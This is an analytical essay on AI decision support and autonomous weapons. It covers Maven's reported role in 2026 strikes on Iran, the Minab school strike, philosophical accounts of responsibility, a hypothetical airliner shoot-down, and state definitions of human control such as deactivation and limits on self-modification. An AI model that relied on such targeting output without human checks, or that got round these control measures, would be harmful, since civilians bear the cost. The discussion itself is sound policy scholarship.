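A good reply is that these tools can also free up time and improve information. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used software to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If software cuts the time to prepare a target from five hours to ten minutes, a planner can spend an extra hour checking it and still finish almost four hours sooner. Software could also compare old and new satellite pictures of every site on a list, which few armies have enough analysts to do by hand.

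Amoroso and colleagues answer this reply for nuclear warning, where the deadline is fixed and verification may use up all the time the software saves. Their answer is much weaker for planned attacks on buildings, because the target usually stays in place and commanders can spend the saved time on checking or on attacking more targets. Amoroso and colleagues want designers to slow down the most consequential decisions, and training that makes operators sceptical of the software as well as familiar with it. Both measures would help, but neither would last long in an organisation that rewards staff for the number of targets they process.

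### The Maven system

The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. It developed from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the 2010s in which Google helped analysts search large amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026).

Maven now analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and that in March the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who say it also helps choose the weapons. Users plan strikes by clicking and dragging in a single program, which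 cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Press accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's model Claude, which runs inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same process, because a point of interest may be close to becoming a target once it appears on a planner's screen.

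Maven's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times. These figures are too old to describe Maven in 2026. They also wouldn't show whether Maven would recognise that a building in a military database had become a school.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the number killed range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. Air Force Times reports that UN and Iranian officials put the number at 168 or more.

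The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite pictures show a wall between the two by 2016. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports from an analysis by The Washington Post. The school also had its own website. Anyone who looked could have found public evidence that the building was a school.

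Much less is certain about why the missiles hit the school. American officials told The New York Times that investigators had found the United States responsible. The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data* cites two sources who said that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used old intelligence. The intelligence may have been old because the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and wrote a note in 2019, but the people choosing targets didn't see it because their computer systems weren't connected.

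Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The reports disagree most about AI's role. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human reviewers and outdated information. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts. Erfan's headline overstates this evidence.

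Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). In an October interview, the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also denied that it was to blame (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026).

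The Pentagon has published no findings that could settle the matter. It said in March that the incident was under investigation, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to withhold the nearly finished report until at least after the 3 November elections. The report was still unreleased on 26 November, according to "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026).

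If the press reports are right, the clearest failure was a lack of independent information. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Several people could have approved the target in good faith because they all relied on the same database error. A faultless algorithm using that database might also have recommended it.

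Lack of time is a poor excuse for this failure. The decision to strike the school did not have to be made within minutes, as it would for an incoming missile, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. Planners may still have been in a hurry because they had so many targets to prepare, but commanders create that kind of time pressure. If Maven let planners skip hours of work in which an analyst would have looked at recent pictures, then the same failure was both overreliance on AI and human error.

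*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, including seven children, in 2021. Crootof is right that the Pentagon shouldn't be able to shift the blame to software, since the Pentagon decides how many people check targets and what they have to look at. But software can make such mistakes less frequent by finding old errors in a database, or more frequent by helping an army act on those errors faster.

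To judge whether human approval was a real check at Minab, we would need to know who approved the target, how long they spent on it, which pictures they saw, and what would have happened if they had refused. None of the reporting so far covers all four.

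## Who is responsible for a component

Someone can approve a target in good faith and still be wrong because another person didn't update a database. Whether anyone is then responsible depends largely on what the people behind each component understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this understanding in their tracing condition, the second of their two conditions for meaningful human control.

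### The tracing condition

Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain why drunk drivers are responsible for their accidents. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes. But she chose to drink knowing that she would drive home, so her responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone secretly drugged her tea instead, the responsibility traces back to that person.

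Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to chains of people and machines. Among those who design, program, operate and deploy a system, at least one person must meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects because of their role.

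A commander could fail either requirement. On the first, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. On the second, they cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions can feel less responsible for the results. A law that makes commanders responsible doesn't help much if they don't see the weapon's actions as their own.

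Their example from aviation shows how responsibility can trace back to a missed check. Modern airliners have software that steers them away from a collision, and in a split-second emergency pilots normally defer to it. Van den Hoven argues that pilots must therefore check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone else check. A pilot who does neither and later can't avoid a collision may be responsible for it. But pilots also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult.

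Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to identify whom to blame after harm occurs and to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent it. Their two requirements don't quite achieve the second aim, because an engineer might understand a weapon and expect to be blamed for it, yet have no power to stop anyone from using it. The tracing condition would work better with a third requirement, that the person can act on what they understand.

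### Whether one person must meet both requirements

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both requirements "at the same time". They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap because each group meets only one requirement.

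The same could happen with one component of the coastal battery. The developer knows that the identification software never discounts old profiles, but assumes that the army deletes them. The library officer knows that keeping the threat library current is their job, but believes that the software ignores profiles more than a year old, so nobody removes them.

Other versions of the condition are looser. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with drone swarms in emergencies, calls for "a responsible human or institution" with the necessary understanding. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes control that several people exercise at different times.

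The condition is too easy to satisfy if an institution can meet it. An army could count as understanding a danger because its files contain a warning, even if the people choosing targets never saw it, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

Requiring one person to understand every detail would be too strict, however, since hardly anyone understands both a missile's software and the battlefield. An army can therefore divide responsibility for the weapon among several people, as long as each of them understands their own component and knows they will answer for it. Both requirements are needed because people are more likely to act on what they know if they expect to answer for the result. The library officer, for example, must know how an old profile could mislead the operator and that the library officer will answer for it. Someone must still understand how the components interact,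 which was the systems officer's job under the integration rule.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Moral responsibility here means deserving blame. People may deserve blame for harm they did not intend if they should have foreseen it and could reasonably have prevented it.

Criminal liability is narrower. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof notes that it usually requires a wilful act, whether by a programmer, designer, manufacturer or commanding officer, though she suggests that recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) may also be enough. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a delay between authorisation and attack lets commanders disclaim knowledge of what the system did.

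*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes how Heller answers this worry by comparing the weapons' mistakes with human ones. A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter hasn't committed a war crime either. The comparison is fair for a single mistake, but an error in a threat library can affect every battery that uses it, while a soldier's error usually affects only that soldier's decisions.

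Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by the people under them. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three elements for it under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. There must be a superior and a subordinate, the superior must have known or had reason to know of the crimes, and the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The superior doesn't need to have wanted the crimes to happen, but is liable only if subordinates committed them.

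State responsibility depends less on anyone's state of mind than other forms of responsibility do. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains, international law treats the conduct of a state's organs, such as its armed forces, as the conduct of the state, whoever or whatever carried it out. The state is responsible only if that conduct also breaches one of its obligations.

| Kind | Knowledge | Intention | Opportunity |
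|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | The person foresaw the harm or should have | Not necessary | The person could reasonably have prevented it |
| Criminal (direct) | The person knew the relevant facts, or at least the risk | Intention or recklessness | The person contributed to the crime |
| Command | The superior knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes | Not necessary | The superior could have prevented or punished them |
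| State | Depends on the obligation, but often not necessary | Usually not necessary | Depends on the obligation, such as a duty to take feasible precautions |

State responsibility can secure compensation for victims, and Crootof proposes relying on it for autonomous weapons. But *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises a scheme by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci with four kinds of responsibility gap, all of which could remain even if a state paid the victims' families in full. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody is in a position to prevent it.

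### An airliner and an old profile

Suppose the battery's threat library contains a profile of a patrol plane that the enemy navy used to fly. Two months ago the navy sold these planes to an airline in a neutral country. One of them approaches the port with 40 passengers. The software matches it to the profile and disregards its civilian transponder signal, because an enemy could fake one. The operator sees a hostile label and approves the launch, and the missile destroys the plane.

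An intelligence bulletin about the sale had reached the library officer twelve days earlier, but the officer hadn't opened it. The army requires weekly updates to the library, and the commander's daily readiness report showed that the last update was five weeks old. The operator had forty seconds to decide, and air traffic control usually takes about a minute to answer a call.

| Person | Knew | Could have known | Could have changed |
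|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Old profiles keep their full weight | Armies sometimes fall behind with updates | The software, so that it flags old profiles |
| Library officer | There were unread bulletins | An airline now flew the plane | The profile, within minutes |
| Commander | Airliners were using the sector | The library was five weeks old | The sector and the rules for firing |
| Operator | The software had labelled the track hostile | The library's age, by asking before the shift | The launch |

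The developer finished the software two years ago and couldn't have known about the sale. But it could have foreseen that some profiles would go out of date, and it could easily have added a warning on the screen. The developer is partly to blame if neither the screen nor the manual told users that old profiles keep their full weight. A clear warning in the manual would weaken this criticism, since the army would then have known what it had to do.

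The library officer had the best opportunity to prevent the deaths, and preventing this kind of error was the officer's job. An officer who neglected the bulletins deserves a good deal of blame. But if 300 bulletins arrive each week and one person has to read them all, much of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work that way. If headquarters never sent the bulletin, the officer may have done nothing wrong.

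The commander didn't need to know about the sale to see the danger. A library five weeks out of date was a good reason to close the sector to airliners, or to forbid firing on a library match alone. A commander who overlooked the date was careless, but one who noticed it, knew that airliners were using the sector and changed nothing may have been reckless. Of the four, only a commander who did this comes close to having committed a crime.

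The operator could have refused to fire but had no particular reason to, and couldn't get an answer from air traffic control in time. Like the pilot with the collision software, the operator could have asked before the shift whether the library was current. If crews normally make this check, the operator deserves some blame for skipping it. If nobody told the crew that profiles go out of date, blaming the operator would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

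Unless the commander was reckless, probably no one committed a war crime. The commander isn't liable under command responsibility either, because the library officer's carelessness isn't a crime. The state may well be responsible, since opening a bulletin is plainly a feasible precaution. This leaves a gap in criminal liability but not in moral responsibility, because at least two people could have foreseen the danger and removed it. In Matthias's Mars vehicle case, by contrast, nobody could have foreseen what the vehicle would learn. The battery case would be similar if the software had changed its own profiles in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

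### Kwik's chain of control

In this case the commander decided poorly because they didn't know the state of the library. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) makes this kind of dependence central to control. It reviews statements about meaningful human control made by states, organisations and scholars from 2013 to 2021, and combines them into five elements that follow the order of a military decision. The main figure is the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon.

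1. Awareness: the Deployer understands the weapon, the place where it will operate and how the two will affect each other.
2. Weaponeering: the Deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all. Kwik considers this the most powerful form of control.
3. Context control: the Deployer restricts the weapon's settings, the area and the time, or keeps a link through which someone can intervene. Kwik notes that sources disagree about whether such a link is necessary.
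4. Predictability: the Deployer can foresee what the weapon is likely to do.
5. Accountability: the Deployer can fairly answer for the result.

The later elements depend on the earlier ones. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the restrictions on it, and awareness and restrictions together make prediction possible. A Deployer can partly make up for poor awareness by restricting the weapon more tightly. The battery's commander could have done this by closing the sector until someone had updated the library. After each attack, the Deployer learns what went wrong and applies that to the next decision.

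Kwik argues that accountability needs a mental part and a causal part. Those who see an accountability gap argue that nobody has both, because the programmer knows the weapon but is far from the attack, while the commander is closer but may not have foreseen the malfunction. Kwik answers that the first and fourth elements give the Deployer the necessary knowledge, and that the second and third are acts that help cause the result. A Deployer who understands a weapon and recklessly sends it somewhere unsuitable has caused the resulting violation, even if the weapon picked the target.

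This answer works when the Deployer is well informed, but it helps less when the Deployer isn't, because a commander who never checked the library's age can plead ignorance. Kwik's chain therefore needs a duty to find out, so that avoidable ignorance is no excuse. One peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* raised the related concern that Kwik might underestimate how opaque AI is. Kwik can reply that a weapon too opaque for its Deployer to understand can't be used lawfully, as he and a co-author argued in 2021.

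For components, a bigger limitation is that the framework covers only the operational phase. Kwik acknowledges that design and acquisition affect what the Deployer can know and restrict, but he leaves others to work out the responsibility of people in those phases. The developer and the library officer would therefore each need a similar chain, beginning with an understanding of how armies use the software and ending with an account of its failures.

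### Control as whatever responsible command requires

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, starts from a duty to find out. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control necessary for responsible command. Commanders have never pulled every trigger themselves, he argues, but the law still expects them to prevent violations by their forces. Designers must therefore build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can do three things:

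- understand what it can and can't do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least when and where it operates
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected

How much more control is needed depends on the weapon and where it is used. Miller imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Far from towns, limits on time and place like Wood's may be enough. Closer to a town, the commander may also need to mark areas where the weapon must not fire. In the town, a person may have to supervise it, and the commander must be able to set it beforehand to stop attacking if jamming cuts the link.

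The third ability is the most distinctive part of Miller's proposal. If a weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, the commander isn't liable for that first incident, but she must report it and make sure someone investigates. If she does nothing and keeps using the weapon where the failure could recur, she may be criminally liable. If investigators can't find out why the AI acted as it did, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

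Miller also considers cases where a higher command overstated the weapon's reliability. The higher commander may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly, and the lower commander may still be liable if she should have known the claim was wrong. At the battery, this rule would apply if headquarters had certified the library as current while the readiness report showed it was out of date.

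Miller claims that a failure can be unforeseeable only the first time. This is too optimistic, because complex software can fail in many unrelated ways. A weapon with twenty hidden flaws could fail in twenty different ways, each killing people before anyone has reason to expect that particular failure. After enough unrelated failures, though, people would have reason to expect more.

The main objection to relying on command responsibility is that it was made for human subordinates. Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* points out that it presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a person is different from controlling a weapon. Unlike a soldier, a battery cannot understand an order or commit a crime. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines the even more basic question of whether an autonomous weapon's behavior can count as an "act" for the purposes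 of legal responsibility.

The doctrine of command responsibility is controversial even when the subordinates are human. In a recorded talk (University of Oxford, 2023), the speaker describes the criticism that it holds superiors who only failed to act responsible for the war crimes themselves. Applying the doctrine to weapons would widen this gap between what superiors did wrong and what they are held guilty of, since there might be no guilty subordinate.

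Spadaro's objection succeeds against Miller's claim about liability but weakens his definition much less. Miller sometimes writes as if a commander could be liable for a weapon's "inappropriate use of force" in the same way as for a soldier's crime, which treats the weapon as a subordinate. But a commander needs to understand, limit and investigate a weapon whether or not it is a subordinate. The commander's real subordinates in the battery are the operator and the library officer, and the duty to train and supervise them is the same whatever the software does. The definition is therefore useful as a list of what designers must make possible, even if a court couldn't convict anyone based on it.

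### Accepting responsibility in advance

None of this identifies anyone to blame when everyone was careful but the weapon still did something nobody could have predicted. Some philosophers think a person could close this gap by accepting responsibility beforehand. In what they call a "moral gambit", the people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon learn as much as they can about it, recognise that it may still surprise them, and voluntarily accept responsibility for whatever it does. In an older version of the idea, a senior official agrees in advance to take whatever blame arises, as one of the burdens of high office.

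Asking a person to accept responsibility in advance for anything unexpected the weapon does has advantages. The victims' families would know who had to answer to them, and the person would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before using the weapon. This differs from simply blaming the most senior officer, because the person must be well informed and free to refuse.

Supporters of the gambit accept it only for weapons meant not to kill, such as those that disable equipment. They argue that with lethal weapons, the person would be gambling with other people's lives, and that the person's own consent doesn't make this permissible. The coastal battery fires lethal missiles, so by their reasoning its commander can't make this gambit.

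Critics of such arrangements think it unfair to blame people for what they couldn't foresee. Suppose two equally careful commanders run identical batteries after making the same promise, and an unforeseeable fault makes one battery shoot down an airliner, killing 40 people. Neither commander behaved worse, so it is hard to see why only one should be guilty of those deaths. For a similar reason, Sparrow objected to holding officers responsible for actions outside their control.

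Consent answers part of this objection. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan can fairly owe the money if the friend can't pay, without having done anything wrong. A commander could likewise agree beforehand to explain what happened, apologise to the families and resign if the weapon kills civilians. It is fair to impose these burdens on someone who freely accepted them. But a promise can't make a careful person guilty, so a court shouldn't treat it as a substitute for intention or recklessness.

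Such a promise also might not be freely made in an army, because a junior officer who refused to sign could lose a promotion. The form might mainly protect the people who chose the weapon. The army might not enforce the promise either. The Pentagon punished no one for the 2021 drone strike in Afghanistan that Crootof compares with the one in Minab. If an army enforced such promises strictly, officers might refuse to use a weapon even when it was safer for civilians than the alternatives.

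A person's promise to take responsibility is more reasonable when it covers only a component they can manage. A library officer with enough time and staff can fairly accept responsibility for removing a profile within a day of learning that it is out of date, but not for everything the identification software might do with the remaining profiles.

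## How states, militaries and campaigners define the required control

A promise about one component can be short and specific, but a government's definition of human control for its weapons must cover a naval gun, a coastal battery and a drone that hunts for tanks. Existing definitions differ mainly on whether someone must be able to intervene after activation, and on how much they require of the weapon itself as well as its user.

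### Two early lists of conditions

Roff and Moyes started from two premises about what most people find unacceptable, and went on to propose four conditions for meaningful human control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
- A human judges and acts in time, and someone could still intervene.
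- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

At the coastal battery, the technology condition applies mainly to the identification software and the missile's seeker. The information condition depends on what the operator's screen shows, and whether the operator can intervene depends on the abort link. Roff and Moyes also expected states to establish control before a war, through design and rules, and to investigate afterwards, so that the operator is not solely responsible.

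Horowitz and Scharre ask for less. They require people to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the army must have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately don't require anyone to be able to intervene after launch, because they think a definition that most past weapons would fail is little use for judging new ones.

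Suppose the battery's abort link is broken, and a commander closes the sector and then turns on automatic mode for ten minutes. Horowitz and Scharre could accept this, while Roff and Moyes would at least have doubts. Horowitz and Scharre have the better answer, because the time limit does much of what the abort link would have done. The requirement that a human be able to intervene matters much more if automatic mode stays on for days.

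### Three roles and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that no single level of control suits every weapon. They instead propose three roles that humans must always be able to play:

- A "fail-safe actor" helps to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack.
- An "accountability attractor" meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility, so that a court could hold this person liable for a crime.
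- A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

They use a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey to describe how much control a weapon allows. The last column applies the scale to the coastal battery.

| Level | What the software does | What the human does | At the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies information | Selects the target and starts the attack | The operator studies a radar track and fires manually |
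| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | The operator picks from a ranked list |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve the attack | Normal mode |
| 4 | Selects a target | Has limited time to veto the attack | Automatic mode with an operator watching |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing | Automatic mode with nobody at the console |

Rules would then determine which of these levels applies, based on the properties of the weapon and its use. Because people can't reliably predict how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter levels by default. States could permit less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement, and only if they were convinced that people could still play all three roles. Anti-missile guns are an obvious candidate for such an exception.

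Letting states list the defensive weapons they want to keep as exceptions partly answers Wood's complaint that demanding human involvement in each attack amounts to a "ban in disguise". But states would have to agree on every exception, and at the Geneva talks they have argued at length over a single adverb. A state that expected no agreement on the exceptions would probably refuse the default rule as well.

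The levels are also a poor measure of how good a person's control is. A commander at level 5 who has emptied the sector may have better control than an operator at level 3 with an outdated threat library. The three roles account for this better, which makes them more useful than the scale. An operator who can't tell an airliner from a patrol plane, for example, is not a fail-safe actor at any level. But the roles also don't specify who has to maintain the threat library.

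### The Red Cross and limits on targets

The Red Cross concentrates on limiting what the weapon may do. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks, and allow use only where civilians are absent. Users would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

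In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. This is because other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status before the weapon strikes. For example, a civilian bus that has been carrying soldiers might return to purely civilian service.

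Limiting attacks to military objects such as tanks and bombers can partly replace a human decision close to the time of attack. A commander's information about a tank goes out of date more slowly than information about a bus, so there is less to check while the weapon is searching. But the limit depends on the identification software. If the software mistakes a civilian plane for a bomber, the weapon could attack it despite a rule allowing attacks only on bombers.

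The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Civilians may look much like fighters, and a soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected at once. Surrender bears directly on control because a person's status can change faster than any commander can update an instruction. The Red Cross also warns in its working paper that police forces might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. This risk of misuse is a reason for a ban even if a careful army could control the weapon.

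### Why the United States prefers judgement

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set these levels. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that no fixed level would suit every situation, and that computers perform some functions better than people do.

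The paper also explained why judgement is a better standard than control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgement, approving each recommended strike by reflex. Conversely, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to let a machine carry out a task that it does more accurately than a person would.

This is a good argument against a narrow, physical idea of control, and it is consistent with Roff and Moyes's premise about the person who presses "fire" without understanding why. But people can also have judgement without control. For example, a commander who learns of a diverted airliner may judge the situation correctly but have no way to switch the battery off.

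The directive deals with part of this problem through its requirements for the weapon itself:

- The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions.
- Operators need an interface that a trained person can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Engineers must test the weapon under realistic conditions and test it again after changes.

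The duty to test again nearly matches the integration rule. But it would have protected the relief flight only if the army had treated the software update, the new library profile and the lower threshold all as changes that needed testing.

Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed sites or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A supervised automatic mode like the battery's might therefore not need this review, though it would still need the tests and the legal review.

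### British involvement and NATO principles

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean real-time supervision, or control through limits that people set beforehand. Taken alone, "involvement" is a looser requirement than judgement or control, since a person can be involved in a decision without affecting it.

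The rest of the policy is more demanding than the slogan, which an army could satisfy by putting a person at the console. It calls for clear human responsibility, defined means of exercising control throughout a system's life, and relevant people who understand the system appropriately. To follow all of this, an army would have to consider the developer and the library officer as well as the operator.

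NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They cover lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. The principles apply to military AI in general, so they also cover decision-support software, which most definitions of autonomous weapons leave out. But they lack detail, and do not specify how long someone reviewing a target should have or which component that person must be able to check.

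### A vague phrase and its replacements

According to the United Nations transcript of the 2025 Geneva talks, Australia said that "meaningful human control" was vague and open to differing interpretations, and that it neither clarified how international humanitarian law (IHL) applies nor gave states concrete guidance. Australia accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as a pragmatic compromise, but objected to placing those words in a section about existing law, because no existing rule of IHL contains them.

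Other delegations disagreed about each word. Finland preferred "involvement", as Britain did, and thought "control" needed the qualifier "context-appropriate". Sweden thought the longer phrase captured both the need for meaningful control and the need to adapt to circumstances. Sierra Leone wanted to return to "meaningful" if "context-appropriate" failed to win consensus. South Korea called the longer phrase the section's core problem and supported the American alternative, "control and human judgement".

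Australia's complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the compromise. The term "context-appropriate" doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, or by what standard. In Crootof's example, three states signed the same declaration but meant different things by it, and they could do the same with the compromise.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots replied in the same session that it still thought "meaningful human control" was the clearest expression, but accepted that "context-appropriate" might be meant to mean the same thing. It conceded that IHL does not explicitly mention human control, but argued that autonomy is the reason a new instrument should mention it. It also said that the later sections of the draft were meant to specify the kind of control required.

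That last point is the best reply to the charge of vagueness, because a broad phrase does little harm if a detailed list follows it. Critics can then debate whether the list is any good. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is plausible for the moral responsibility of individuals but too strong as a claim about law, since a state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even when no individual had enough control to deserve blame.

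To address Australia's objection about placement, the Chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

### The control measures of December 2025

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains five measures by which states "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control:

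- Chain of command: people operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions, and gives due regard to ethics.
- Scale: those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
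- Self-modification: the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.
- Deactivation: someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Perimeter: the weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The limits on scale are close to Wood's account of control set in advance. But the draft gives no figures, so how strict the limits are depends on how "adequately" is interpreted.

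The measure on self-modification addresses Matthias's worry about a machine that learns after release. It would stop the battery from rewriting its own profiles during a raid. It would not have saved the relief flight, because people made all the changes in that case.

The words "and/or" considerably weaken the measure on deactivation. A loitering drone that nobody can contact but that destroys itself after six hours would satisfy the measure, even if refugees arrived in the second hour.

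Other parts of the draft deal with understanding and call on states to test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, provide understandable interfaces, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The draft does not require that operators have enough time to examine a target, an independent source of information, or protection from punishment for a reasonable refusal, so an army could follow it closely and still leave its operators unable to catch a wrong target.

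### From the December draft to the adopted report

States negotiated this text until the evening of 4 September 2026. A July draft kept a requirement for human judgement and control with four specific measures, according to the Red Cross working paper. The Chair circulated a revision and explained the changes on 3 September, and the Group adopted its report the next day. The table compares the December draft with the changes that the Red Cross, the Chair and national delegations described.

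| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Chain of command | Responsible chain of command and control | Still present in the 3 September revision |
| Self-modification | No "significant" change to mission parameters without a human | The 3 September revision used "material" as its threshold |
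| Targets | Only military objects | Restriction gone by July |
| Understanding | States ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and effects | States ensure that people can understand its use and effects |
| Manufacture and acquisition | States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons they can't use lawfully | Paragraph removed on 3 September |

The United States and South Korea had supported the wording of the new name in 2025. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the Chair used it when he presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting for the treaty's Review Conference. "Human" applied to both judgement and control in the old phrase, but in the new one it clearly applies only to judgement. A government could argue that a commander supplies the judgement once, before launch, and that an automatic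 limiter supplies the control afterwards. That might be good enough for a short mission in an empty area, but the wording would allow the same argument for a long mission in a town.

Shortly before the adoption, Turkey gave a restrictive reading of "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, it understood the phrase as neither setting a new legal standard beyond IHL nor requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few definitions require such constant control, and Roff and Moyes do not.

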